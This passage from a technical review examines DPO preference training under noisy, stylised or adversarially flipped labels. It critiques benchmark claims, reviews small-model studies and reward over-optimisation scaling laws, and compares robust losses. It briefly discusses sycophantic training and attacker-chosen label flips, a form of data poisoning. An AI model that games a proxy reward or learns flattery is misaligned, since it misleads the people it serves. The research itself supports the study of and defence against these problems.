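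All six models score between 0.460 and 0.478 on MMLU. The authoritative model's mean score is 2.6 points below the SFT model's, and the sycophantic model's "49% drop" is a relative fall of less than 5%. Breuch and Cardoso Ferreira call the rise from 0.28 to 0.78 after SFT dramatic, but the mean score rose only from 0.486 to 0.514.

Rankings exaggerate small differences because a lead of any size counts the same. The persuasive model beat the sycophantic one by 0.001 on MMLU and the SFT model by 0.060 on BoolQ, and each lead adds 1/25 to the persuasive model's mean win rate. The six mean win rates must also average 0.5, so some models will look poor even if all six are good.

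More than half of the authoritative model's fall comes from QuAC, where it dropped from 0.332 to 0.256. The project scored QuAC and NaturalQuestions by F1, which measures how many words a reply shares with a reference answer and penalises extra words. A three-word reply that matches the reference exactly scores 1, but a twelve-word reply containing the same three words scores 0.4. A model that has learned to elaborate can therefore lose points on QuAC even when its replies contain the correct answer.

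The tests were probably also small. Every BoolQ score in the appendix is a multiple of 0.01, which suggests that the project used 100 questions, and the HellaSwag scores all fit a test of 300 questions. At those sizes, BoolQ and HellaSwag alone give the mean score a standard error of about 1.1 points. By Wang's rule for paired comparisons, a difference between two means would have to exceed 2.2 points to be significant, and the error from the other three tests raises that threshold. The authoritative model's fall is borderline at best, and the UltraFeedback model's fall of 2.0 points could easily be chance.

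### Calibration and robustness

The same problem affects the calibration results. The mean win rate for calibration fell from 0.64 after SFT to 0.16 after DPO on UltraFeedback, which looks like a collapse. The underlying measure is calibration error, so lower is better:

| Model | MMLU | HellaSwag | BoolQ | QuAC | Mean error, five tests | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.146 | 0.147 | 0.265 | 0.079 | 0.151 | 0.64 |
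| SFT | 0.149 | 0.160 | 0.240 | 0.077 | 0.149 | 0.64 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.192 | 0.195 | 0.256 | 0.101 | 0.180 | 0.16 |
| Authoritative | 0.189 | 0.187 | 0.113 | 0.180 | 0.170 | 0.32 |
| Sycophantic | 0.187 | 0.201 | 0.146 | 0.020 | 0.129 | 0.60 |
| Persuasive | 0.173 | 0.189 | 0.093 | 0.040 | 0.124 | 0.64 |

The UltraFeedback model's mean error rose by about three points. The sycophantic and persuasive models had a lower mean error than the SFT model, mostly because of lower error on BoolQ and QuAC. But on MMLU and HellaSwag, the error rose in all four DPO models, by between 2.4 and 4.3 points. These increases are modest but consistent, and they suggest overconfidence on multiple-choice questions. They aren't evidence that the labels caused it, since DPO can make a model overconfident even when every label is right.

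The rankings hide one large drop in robustness. HELM measures robustness by altering each question, for instance with typing errors, and taking the model's worst result. On BoolQ the SFT model scored 0.45 and the sycophantic model 0.16, a gap far too large to be chance, even on 100 questions. The sycophantic model came last, but mean win rate ignores the size of the gap, so its mean win rate for robustness is still 0.56, the third highest. Breuch and Cardoso Ferreira list robustness among the sycophantic model's gains.

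The MMLU and HellaSwag robustness columns repeat the accuracy scores, so they don't measure performance on altered questions. On the other three tests, the sycophantic model has the lowest average of the six models. This is the project's strongest evidence that preference training damaged performance on a task with checkable answers, but it comes from a single test.

### What changed besides the preferences

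Even an accurate measure of the fall would not tell us what caused it, because the four DPO runs differed in several ways:

| | UltraFeedback | Stylised versions |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.1 | 0.0075 |
| Length of training | Two passes through the data | 100 steps |
| Limit on the size of each update (gradient clipping) | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Source of the chosen answers | The original models | Gemma 3 12B |

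Each step used 32 pairs, so the stylised runs saw about 3,200 pairs. Two passes through this version of UltraFeedback (about 61,000 pairs) come to roughly 38 times as many. But the stylised runs had a β about 13 times smaller, which allowed the model to move much further from the reference. If every pair had the average validation loss, the UltraFeedback run (0.60) would have widened the gap in log-probability between the two answers by about 2, and the sycophantic run (0.10) by about 300. The differences between these models may therefore reflect how far they moved as much as which style they learned.

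Breuch and Cardoso Ferreira chose the gentler schedule because the stylised models began to produce degenerate text. Their scores therefore come from runs stopped early to avoid a collapse, and longer training might have produced a much larger loss. They acknowledge that the different settings confound the comparison with plain UltraFeedback. They do not make clear whether the stylised runs started from the SFT model or from the one already trained on UltraFeedback.

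The project did not test label noise, because it replaced the chosen answers and kept the labels. Those labels may still have been right, since a Gemma answer in an odd tone may have been better than the rejected answer paired with it. To separate the effect of tone from the effect of a new author, the project would have needed a fourth rewritten dataset in which Gemma answered in a neutral style. GPT-4 supplied the labels in the plain dataset, so that dataset does not test human bias, although the paper describes the labels as human judgements and attributes the weaker scores to flaws in human preferences.

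The project's validation accuracies probably compare the two answers' raw probabilities without subtracting the reference model's. Accuracy was 86% for the authoritative data, 76% for the sycophantic and 62% for the persuasive, with losses of 0.21, 0.10 and 0.15. If accuracy meant the share of pairs with a positive margin, 38% of the persuasive pairs would each have a loss of at least 0.69, and the average loss would be at least 0.26 rather than the reported 0.15. Comparing raw probabilities would also explain why the authoritative run began with a much higher accuracy than the others, even though every margin starts at zero. That higher starting accuracy suggests that authoritative answers were already closer to how the SFT model wrote, which Breuch and Cardoso Ferreira also infer.

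The three stylised runs shared the same settings, so comparisons among them are fairer. A hundred steps of DPO on extreme flattery made a small model much less useful while leaving its average test score almost unchanged. The evidence for this loss of usefulness is the judges' poor assessments of the sycophantic model, its failure on altered BoolQ questions and its own outputs. The project does not support the claim that stylised preferences halve accuracy, and it provides no evidence about the effect of wrong labels.

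### Other experiments on models below 3B

Najafi and Fyshe ran DPO on two models that are smaller still, SmolLM2 with 135 million and 360 million parameters, after SFT on the same smol-smoltalk data. They compared win rates against each model's own SFT version with average accuracy on ten tests:

| Model | Highest accuracy | Highest win rate | Accuracy at the highest win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 33.1% | 16.3% | 32.8% |
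| SmolLM2-360M | 36.6% | 71.8% | 35.0% |

The 135M model lost to its SFT version on at least five prompts in six, whichever setting and checkpoint Najafi and Fyshe chose. The difference between this model and the 360M model may come mainly from the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, rather than from the 135M model being too small for DPO. Its learning rate was ten times the 360M model's, and Najafi and Fyshe had chosen both rates by held-out preference accuracy, which is a poor guide.

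The 135M model's accuracy was already close to the roughly 29% that guessing would average on these ten tests, so it had little room to fall. Its steady benchmark average therefore doesn't show that DPO left its abilities intact.

Two experiments with correct labels suggest that DPO adds little at this scale. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (Feng and Yang, 2026) used GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019. The main task was to decide whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing. Every preference pair had the correct verdict as the chosen answer and the wrong verdict as the rejected one.

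| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 89.87% |
| DPO only | 89.46% |
| Three passes of SFT, then DPO | 89.77% |
| Nine passes of SFT, then DPO | 90.05% |

Adding DPO to the best SFT model raised the score by 0.18 points. The standard error on 40,430 test questions is about 0.15 points, so the gain could be due to chance, and each figure comes from a single run. Feng and Yang also used the same questions to pick the best checkpoint. LoRA, which saves compute by updating only a small set of added weights, scored more than a point lower than updating all the weights, a larger difference than the one from adding DPO.

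DPO alone nearly matched SFT because the pairs contained the same information as the SFT labels. Flipping a label in this task would therefore teach the model a wrong verdict directly, unlike in ordinary preference training, where flipping the label between two essays leaves most facts in both untouched. Feng and Yang did not flip any labels, but their experiment is a useful baseline for a test that does.

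Their second task was to continue Shakespeare's sonnets, with the real continuation as the chosen answer and GPT-2's own attempt as the rejected one. The score for overlap with the original text rose by 0.19 points with 97 pairs, and by 0.28 with 65 pairs on unseen sonnets. Both gains could be sampling noise, because the score varied by about 0.28 between random samples from one SFT model. Adding more rejected attempts for the same 65 sonnets, for 325 pairs in total, gave no gain. Feng and Yang attribute this to unstable training caused by repeating a narrow set of prompts.

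*MedLLM* (2026) reports a similar result for medical questions on a model with about 100 million parameters. DPO sharply widened the margin between correct and incorrect answers but changed accuracy only slightly. The paper concludes that DPO at this scale refines the model's existing knowledge and does not add any.

### Noisy labels at five sizes

Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) give the most direct comparison of noisy labels across model sizes in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*. To save on human labelling, they used 500 labelled pairs to train a probe for each model, a very simple classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. The probe then labelled up to 50,000 more pairs. On HH-RLHF, the probes disagreed with the original labels on 38 to 43% of pairs.

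Galatolo and Beloucif trained each model with DPO on the probe's labels, on the original labels and on labels assigned at random. A 14-billion-parameter model then compared answers to 500 prompts. Leaving out ties, the model trained on probe labels won this share of the comparisons:

| Model | Against original labels | Against random labels | Against the SFT model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 21% | 47% | 63% |
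| Llama 3.2 1B | 29% | 54% | 61% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36% | 55% | 59% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 26% | 52% | 57% |
| Qwen3 14B | 33% | 53% | 79% |

The noisy labels harmed the smallest model most, and it lost about four in five comparisons with its counterpart trained on the original labels. But the harm did not fall steadily with model size, since the 4B model did worse than the 1B and 3B models. The probes' accuracy also varied between models, so the models received different amounts of noise.

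The middle column is more surprising. At every size, the probe's labels were hardly better than chance, and none of the five results is clearly different from 50%, yet all the models trained on these labels beat their SFT versions. This suggests that the judge might also have preferred models trained with DPO on random labels to the SFT models, although Galatolo and Beloucif do not report that comparison. Such a result would conflict with the early T5-Large experiment, where models trained on 50% noise lost to the SFT model.

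The 0.6B model also occasionally produced degenerate text. With DPO, it did so more often when trained on the probe's labels than on the original labels. Galatolo and Beloucif suspect that its small size makes it more susceptible to noise. They ran no mathematics or knowledge tests, so these results only concern preference quality.

Small models are also poor sources of labels. When Galatolo and Beloucif asked Qwen3 0.6B to judge pairs directly, it matched the original labels 49.6 to 50.2% of the time on three datasets, about the same as guessing. A probe on the same model reached 57.7, 62.1 and 75.3%, so the model's activations contain some information about which answer is better that its direct judgements fail to reflect. If a developer used a model of this size to label its own training data, the labels would be close to pure noise.

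### Does over-optimisation depend on size?

If small models are more fragile, they should pass the point where further training hurts sooner than large ones do. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, first measured this point carefully, for reinforcement learning and for picking the best of several answers. They used one reward model as the "gold" standard of quality and trained smaller reward models on its labels. Optimising against a smaller model first raised the gold score and then lowered it. For reinforcement learning, the curve has the form

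$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here $R$ is the gain in true quality, KL is the distance from the starting model, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that vary smoothly with the size of the smaller reward model. The gain peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. It falls back to zero when $d$ is $e$ times as large, where KL is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so it was not obvious that the same curve would apply. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* by training Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related losses at seven values of β, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

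Win rates rose and then fell as the models moved further from the reference. In the runs with the loosest constraint, the 6.9B model performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The formula above fit the curves well, with about half the error of a quadratic in KL, although a quadratic in $d$ fit about as well.

At the same β, the 1B model moved much further from the reference than the two larger models did, reached lower win rates and began to over-optimise almost at once. The 6.9B model was the least prone to over-optimisation. A β chosen on the larger models would therefore have let the small one move too far from the reference.

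Small models also relied more on simple features. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues measured how well an answer's length alone predicted the model's gain in log-probability for that answer. Length was a much better predictor in the 1B model than in the two larger ones. The researchers suggest that a model with limited capacity learns the easiest pattern that fits the labels. If so, a length bias in the data would harm a small model more, because it is less able to learn the subtler features that make an answer good.

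The study is now mainly of historical interest. Its largest model has 6.9 billion parameters, the Pythia models it used date from 2023, and its only measure was GPT-4's preference. It also used the dataset's own labels without adding errors to them.

Later evidence is mixed. Im and Li compared a 3B and an 8B Llama model and also found the smaller one less robust to flipped labels. But *ADPO* (2025) trained toy networks of three sizes under heavy label noise, and extra capacity did not help standard DPO, which scored 0.420, 0.440 and 0.416 from smallest to largest. The paper's explanation is that a larger network can memorise more of the wrong labels, but differences this small probably don't need explaining.

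*The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent study, trained Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters with many combinations of learning rate and β. On tests of chat quality scored by a judge, the 0.6B model did best at the highest learning rate tried, 8 × 10⁻⁶, the 1.7B model at 4 × 10⁻⁶, and the three larger models at 4 × 10⁻⁷. This pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that small models are always the fragile ones. It is not quite the reverse of the Pythia result, however, because large networks generally need smaller learning rates and the study does not compare models at equal KL.

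Poor settings alone can make a large model worse after DPO than after SFT. In runs of the 4B model that all used the same preference data, the best DPO model scored 176 Elo points above the SFT model and about 295 above the worst DPO model. The worst DPO model was therefore about 119 points below the SFT model, which means it would win about one in three comparisons against it.

### What carries over to larger models

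Many researchers use small models as stand-ins for large ones because they need less compute. Mahadik and colleagues tested how well this works by ranking the same nine combinations of learning rate and β at every model size. On chat quality, the rankings for the 0.6B and 1.7B models agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.70, and those for the 4B, 8B and 14B models agreed with one another to varying degrees. Every correlation between the two groups was negative, from −0.72 to −0.13, meaning that settings that worked well on a small model tended to work badly on a large one.

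Conclusions about data can also fail to transfer from small models to larger ones. Mahadik and colleagues repeated the nine runs on UltraFeedback instead of their main dataset. At 0.6B, the same combination of settings was best for both datasets across all eleven tests combined. At 8B and 14B, the best combination for the main dataset was the worst of the nine for UltraFeedback. A researcher who looked only at the smallest model would have concluded that the best settings don't depend on the preference data.

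Measurements of preference quality become unreliable below about a billion parameters. Two judges, one from the Qwen family and one from the Gemma family, ranked the nine models almost identically at every size from 1.7B up, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.98. At 0.6B the correlation was −0.27, possibly because the nine models at that size gave answers too similar for a judge to separate. The two judges in the Stanford project may have disagreed about UltraFeedback for the same reason, although they also used different prompts and scales. Each combination in the Qwen3 study had only one training run, so chance could explain some of the disagreement between sizes, but it cannot explain why two judges ranked the same answers so differently.

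Rankings of training methods also change with model size. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) compared methods that use both the preference label and the size of the quality gap between the two answers. Its variant RDPO came third on SmolLM2-135M, tied with two others at 360M and was clearly ahead at 1.7B. A method for handling noisy labels that performs best on a very small model may therefore not be the best choice for a larger one.

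The general shape of a relationship seems to transfer between model sizes better than the exact numbers. *Over-optimisation* followed the same rising and falling curve in Pythia models of all three sizes, but with different peaks. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also finds a shared pattern, with quality growing with the square root of the logarithm of the number of preference comparisons until too little optimisation becomes the limit. This formula fitted best among four candidates when the model that learned the preferences had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. It implies that going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise the gain by only about 40%. These experiments selected or reweighted answers without training a language model on the preferences, so they are indirect evidence about DPO.

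A small model can show that a mechanism exists and roughly what form it takes, and it takes little enough compute to train many times with different seeds. Developers cannot use the results to predict how many points a large model would lose, or to decide which β to use or how much noise is safe. A small model is also not necessarily the worst case, because although noisy or biased data may disrupt it more easily, it has less capability to lose and may have none that a hard test can detect.

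Qwen 2.5 0.5B would still be a reasonable model for studying the Stanford project's question. It scores about 46% on MMLU, well above chance, so the full test could reveal a loss of a point or two. Someone could repeat the project at little cost with flipped labels and the controls described earlier. A clear loss would show that wrong labels can damage capability in at least one model. If there were no loss, a larger model with more mathematical ability to lose would still have to be tested separately.

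## Which remedies work, and do they protect capability?

A developer who suspects that many labels are wrong can change the loss so that wrong labels do less damage, or look for the suspect pairs and remove, reweight or reverse them. Several of these remedies raise win rates when experimenters flip labels at random, but few of the studies also measured task capability.

### Corrections that use the noise rate

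Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, proposed conservative DPO (cDPO) in 2023. It applies label smoothing, which treats every label as correct with probability 1−ε and mixes in some of the loss for the reversed label:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)$$

Here $m$ is the margin, as before. Robust DPO (rDPO), which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan published in 2024, subtracts the reversed loss instead of adding it:

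$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

If a random share ε of the labels is flipped, the reversed terms cancel on average. The corrected loss is therefore unbiased, meaning that its expected value equals DPO's loss on correct labels.

The two formulas look alike but push in very different ways. As *When Human Preferences Flip* shows, cDPO subtracts ε from the weight that DPO gives a pair, while rDPO adds ε/(1−2ε). For a margin of 1 and ε = 0.2, the slopes of the three losses are:

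- DPO: −σ(−1) = −0.27
- cDPO: −(0.27 − 0.20) = −0.07
- rDPO: −(0.27 + 0.33) = −0.60

A negative slope means that training raises the margin. With cDPO, the slope reaches zero at a margin of ln 4, or about 1.39, and training lowers any margin above that. With rDPO, the slope stays below −0.33, so training keeps raising the margin however large it becomes.

The figure of 1.39 is also the balance point that plain DPO reaches when 20% of labels are flipped. On noisy labels, cDPO therefore applies the same brake twice. If all pairs share one margin, as in the earlier derivation, the results are:

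| Loss, with ε set to 0.2 | Final margin, clean labels | Final margin, 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | No limit | 1.39 |
| cDPO | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| rDPO | No limit | No limit |

Both methods need an estimate of the noise rate ε. A wrong estimate in cDPO only changes where the margin stops. In rDPO, an estimate that is too high does more harm than one that is too low. If the true rate is 20% and the developer assumes 10%, the margin settles at 1.95, which is a partial correction. If the developer assumes 30%, the average loss has no minimum, and training keeps pushing the margin up. Since published noise rates depend so much on what is treated as the correct label, a low estimate is safer.

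Even with the right flip rate ε, rDPO cancels the effect of flipped labels only on average. A large network that memorises individual pairs can keep lowering the loss on flipped pairs as well as correct ones.

### Losses that do not need an exact rate

Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO), which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, gives every pair the same target margin of ½:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \frac{1}{\beta^2}\left(m-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

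With 20% of labels flipped, IPO's average target margin falls to 0.3. IPO doesn't require an estimate of the noise rate, and it stops the margin from growing without limit. But the gradient from a pair grows in proportion to the distance between its margin and the target, so a flipped label that the model strongly contradicts produces a very large gradient, whereas in DPO the gradient levels off.

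Dr. DPO takes the opposite approach and gives less weight to pairs with a high loss. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, define it as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Dr. DPO}} = -\beta' \log \operatorname{mean}\left[\sigma(m)^{1/\beta'}\right]$$

where the mean runs over the pairs and β′ is a new setting, 1 by default. Each pair's DPO weight is multiplied by $\sigma(m)^{1/\beta'}$ and rescaled. In an example from Wu and colleagues, one pair has a loss of 0.1 and a mislabelled one has a loss of 1.0. With β′ at 0.1, their extra weights are about 2 and 0.

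Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, derive another loss, UDPO. It asks how likely the observed label is if a correct label is flipped with probability ε. Leaving out a constant, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UDPO}} = -\log\left[(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(m)+\varepsilon\,\sigma(-m)\right]$$

The following weights show how hard one pair pushes under each loss, before Dr. DPO's rescaling:

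| Margin of the labelled pair | DPO | Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | UDPO, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (model agrees with the label) | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| −1 (model disagrees) | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| −3 (model strongly disagrees) | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

DPO updates the model most strongly on pairs whose labels contradict the model's current ranking. The other two losses shrink the update when the contradiction is strong. This helps when the label is wrong, but it discards the most informative pairs when the model is wrong. These methods therefore rely on the model ranking most pairs correctly early in training. A consistent bias can prevent this, which fits Dr. DPO's poor results in the earlier test with labels flipped by length.

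Wang and colleagues prove that UDPO still has the right optimum if the developer overestimates ε. But the proof assumes that a correct label always favours the better answer, which leaves out near-ties. For these, setting ε high trains the model to prefer one answer strongly. Suppose that careful judges prefer one answer 70% of the time, and that a developer sets ε to 0.4 as a precaution. UDPO then cannot predict any label with more than 60% confidence, which is below the true 70%, so training raises the margin without limit, whereas plain DPO would settle at a margin of 0.85.

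### Win rates after flipping labels

Wang and colleagues compared these losses on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-1.7B, using the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts. They flipped 0, 20 or 40% of the labels, on top of any errors already there, and GPT-5 compared each model with its SFT version. These are the win rates for the Llama model:

| Loss | HH, 0% | HH, 20% | HH, 40% | TL;DR, 0% | TL;DR, 20% | TL;DR, 40% |
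|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 | 72.2 | 64.6 | 56.1 |
| cDPO | 85.3 | 80.2 | 70.9 | 69.6 | 61.0 | 57.0 |
| IPO | 85.6 | 89.3 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.3 | 69.3 |
| rDPO | 88.0 | 89.3 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 83.5 | 77.3 |
| Dr. DPO | 88.2 | 88.2 | 81.6 | 86.8 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| UDPO | 90.8 | 90.4 | 85.6 | 86.3 | 85.3 | 77.2 |

With 40% of the labels flipped, DPO lost about 16 points on each dataset, while Dr. DPO lost 6.6 and 3.9. Label smoothing made almost no difference. Dr. DPO's advantage was smaller on Qwen3-1.7B, where DPO fell from 75.4% to 58.2% on HH-RLHF and Dr. DPO fell from 80.2% to 68.2%.

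Some of the robust losses were already far ahead of plain DPO on TL;DR without any added label flips. Wang and colleagues attribute such gains to errors in the original data. Tuning may also have contributed, because they searched for the best settings for each method, and most of the robust losses have a setting that plain DPO lacks. The ranking also changes with the dataset. On UltraFeedback with no added flips, Llama-3.1-8B scored 65.4% with DPO and 65.8% with Dr. DPO, compared with 72.1% for rDPO, 72.7% for IPO and 74.3% for UDPO.

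Luo and colleagues also ran rDPO and cDPO in their experiment with flipped UltraFeedback labels, where 50% means parity with DPO trained on unflipped labels. They gave both methods the true noise rate, which a developer would not have:

| Labels flipped | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45.9% | 43.9% | 49.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 36.6% | 46.6% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 29.9% | 40.0% |

rDPO recovered most of the loss at 10% but only about a third of it at 30%. cDPO was worse than doing nothing, as we would expect if it brakes twice. It isn't always worse, though. When *When Human Preferences Flip* made flips depend on the pair, on data with a wide gap between the two answers, cDPO won 62.3% of comparisons at a 20% noise rate and DPO only 30.0%. Capping the margin may have limited how far the model followed whole groups of wrong labels.

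The original test of Dr. DPO, now mainly of historical interest, used Pythia-2.8B and HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the model's answers with the dataset's chosen answers. Flipping 40% of the labels lowered DPO's win rate from 54.4% to 49.0% but raised Dr. DPO's from 56.7% to 61.7%. Worse labels should not improve a model, so the rise probably reflects variation between runs or in the judging, and the size of Dr. DPO's lead is uncertain.

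### How well can anyone find the wrong labels?

Finding the flipped pairs would be better than weakening every pair, because a developer could then reverse the labels and recover the information. But a single label says little about itself. Luo and colleagues calculate the lowest possible error rate for deciding whether a label has been flipped, assuming that the true reward gap $d$ is known and that a flip is as likely as not:

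$$\text{error rate} = \frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}}$$

Even a perfect detector is wrong 27% of the time when the gap is 1, and 5% when the gap is 3. A detector can therefore catch clear-cut mistakes in principle, but not mistakes about close calls.

Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model, can help identify mislabelled pairs. In perplexity-aware correction, a 2024 method from Kong and colleagues, a developer first trains a helper model on a small set of checked pairs, then flags any pair whose chosen answer has a much higher perplexity under that model than the rejected one. This could work well for an answer like the one about talking with the dog. It seems less suited to mathematics, where a wrong solution can read as smoothly as a right one.

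After a warm-up with plain DPO, *PLC-DPO* compares each pair's margin under the model being trained with a running average. It treats a margin well above average as evidence that the label is correct, one well below as evidence that the label is flipped, and one close to average as evidence of a tie. It then combines three losses, weighted by this evidence: ordinary DPO, DPO with the label reversed, and a loss that discourages any large margin.

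Luo and colleagues propose RW-DPO, which gives each preference pair a reliability weight $w$ between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, ½ ignores the pair, and 0 reverses the label. A penalty keeps the weight at exactly 1 unless the model clearly contradicts the label. In their language-model runs, they chose settings that reduce the influence of suspect pairs without reversing their labels.

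They tested both methods in the same experiment as the losses above:

| Labels flipped | PLC-DPO | RW-DPO | Share of RW-DPO's correction that fell on flipped pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53.8% | 52.8% | Not applicable |
| 10% | 53.7% | 53.4% | 26% |
| 20% | 54.2% | 53.7% | 43% |
| 30% | 54.0% | 55.1% | 51% |

RW-DPO and PLC-DPO both beat clean-label DPO at every noise rate, but neither was good at finding the flipped pairs. RW-DPO flagged about 30% of the flipped pairs and 11 to 13% of the correct ones. In a set of 1,000 pairs with 200 flips, it would flag roughly 60 flipped pairs and 100 correct ones. PLC-DPO spread its correction evenly, so the share that fell on flipped pairs was no higher than chance. One likely reason is that it measures margins from the average, so a pair can look suspect even when the model agrees with its label.

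*PLC-DPO* itself reports better detection on Qwen2.5-7B. With 20% of labels corrupted, a corrupted pair received a higher flip score than one whose label was left unchanged about 73% of the time. The larger model may have had more informative margins, and the experimenters corrupted the labels differently. But PLC-DPO also improved on DPO when no labels were flipped, and its win rate at 1.5 billion parameters did not depend on finding the flips. Much of its benefit may therefore come from restraining training in general.

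FA-DPO, from *When Human Preferences Flip*, uses the same loss as UDPO but estimates a separate flip probability, ε, for each preference pair. A logistic regression predicts ε from the answers' lengths, their perplexity and the margin. Training alternates between the regression and the language model. If the predicted ε exceeds ½, the language model is trained to favour the answer labelled as rejected.

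With 40% of labels flipped, training with FA-DPO instead of DPO raised Llama-3.1-8B's win rate from 56.1% to 68.5% and Mistral-7B's from 35.4% to 59.0%. The test suited FA-DPO unusually well, because the experimenters chose which labels to flip using a logistic model of features similar to those the method uses. Real annotators' mistakes may depend on things such features don't capture, such as whether the annotator knows the subject.

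A developer can also judge the annotators instead of the pairs. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, consider chatbot users who occasionally see two answers and click on one. Some read both, and others click at random. To tell them apart, a developer generates one answer with a strong model and the other with a weak one. If attentive users prefer the strong model's answer with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η chooses it with probability

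$$\frac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu-\frac{1}{2}\right)$$

When μ is 0.98, a user with an η of 0.98 picks the strong model about 97% of the time and a user with an η of 0.2 picks it about 60% of the time, so fifty clicks are enough to tell them apart. The method fails when the two models are equally good, because every user then picks each model half the time. If the strong model wins 98% of the time, a developer could simply label its answer as chosen without collecting users' choices, as Geng and colleagues did with their pairs of small models.

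Yeh and Li built PrefCleanBench to compare 13 ways of cleaning preference data under one protocol, across several datasets, models and training methods. A shared protocol matters because each new method tends to look best in the paper that introduces it. The benchmark measures win rates and reward-model scores, so it does not show whether cleaning protects mathematical or coding ability. Gao and colleagues' tests of a confidence filter do not show this either, and the filter did not help against randomly flipped preference labels.

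The worst case for all these methods is an attacker who chooses which labels to flip. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes removing or down-weighting the pairs whose reversal could change training most. This approach requires an upper limit on the number of flips, can discard good data, and has guarantees only for a simplified class of models.

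### The price on clean labels

A method that discounts labels can lose useful information when the labels are right. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports an example with its method, DPO-PRO. DPO-PRO needs graded labels, such as "70% of judges preferred the first answer", and shifts each one away from the answer the model currently ranks higher, with larger shifts for labels closer to 50%. In one of the paper's settings, a 70% label becomes about 56% if the model already ranks the first answer higher. A label of 100% does not move, so with ordinary yes-or-no labels DPO-PRO is the same as DPO.

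They trained Llama 3 8B to write formulas for a maternal health programme in India. The formulas determine which women receive phone calls from health workers. GPT-4o mini compared the outcomes with those of formulas in the training data:

| Labels flipped | DPO | Dr. DPO | DPO-PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55.0% | 40.0% | 35.3% |
| 30% | 45.0% | 54.8% | 63.9% |

On clean labels, plain DPO led DPO-PRO by almost 20 points. But the table is not a reliable estimate of how much performance robust methods lose on clean labels. DPO-PRO's win rate nearly doubled when the labels got worse, and Dr. DPO's rose by 15 points, which suggests that chance or some feature of this task had a large effect.

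The loss in performance was much smaller on UltraFeedback. With no added noise and GPT-4o mini as the judge, DPO had a win rate of 43.8% and DPO-PRO had between 40.3% and 43.2%, depending on how much label error it was set to allow for. When Kim and colleagues used a reward model as the judge, the mildest version of DPO-PRO had a higher win rate than DPO, at 32.6% compared with 29.8%.

The harm a remedy does when labels are clean is hard to measure on datasets such as UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, because their original labels already contain errors. The wide-gap data in *When Human Preferences Flip* is a better test, since DPO ranked 98.9% of its held-out pairs correctly, which suggests few labels are wrong. With no added flips, DPO won 87.0% of comparisons with the SFT model. rDPO won 77.3%, and ROPO, which can discard suspect pairs but not reverse them, won 70.5%. cDPO and FA-DPO were slightly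 ahead of DPO, at 88.4% and 88.7%. rDPO's lower win rate fits the derivation above, in which assuming too much noise makes it overcorrect.

Luo and colleagues found the same order in a simulation where they knew the true preferences. With no flipped preferences, the relative error was 0.16 for DPO, 0.18 for RW-DPO and 0.45 for rDPO. Methods that leave most pairs unchanged seem to reduce performance less on clean data than methods that correct every pair by the same amount.

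### Did anyone measure task capability?

For most of these remedies, the main results contain only measures of preference quality:

| Remedy | What it needs | Outcomes in the main results |
|---|---|---|
| UDPO | An upper limit on the noise rate | Win rate |
| Dr. DPO | One extra setting | Ranking accuracy, win rate |
| DPO-PRO | Graded labels | Win rate, reward score |
| PLC-DPO | Informative margins | Win rate |
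| RW-DPO | Informative margins | Win rate |
| FA-DPO | Features that predict mistakes | Ranking accuracy, win rate |
| Filtering inattentive users | Many labels per user | Win rate, reward score, MMLU, GSM8K |

Cai and Li simulated 400 users, using a reward model to supply an attentive user's choices, and trained on about 20,000 labels. In one version, 80% of users were highly attentive and the rest mostly clicked at random. In the other, attentiveness varied smoothly around an average of 0.75. A random click is wrong half the time, so the noise rates work out at about 9% in the first version and about 12.5% in the second. Cai and Li then kept only the 80% of users who seemed most attentive and ran DPO again.

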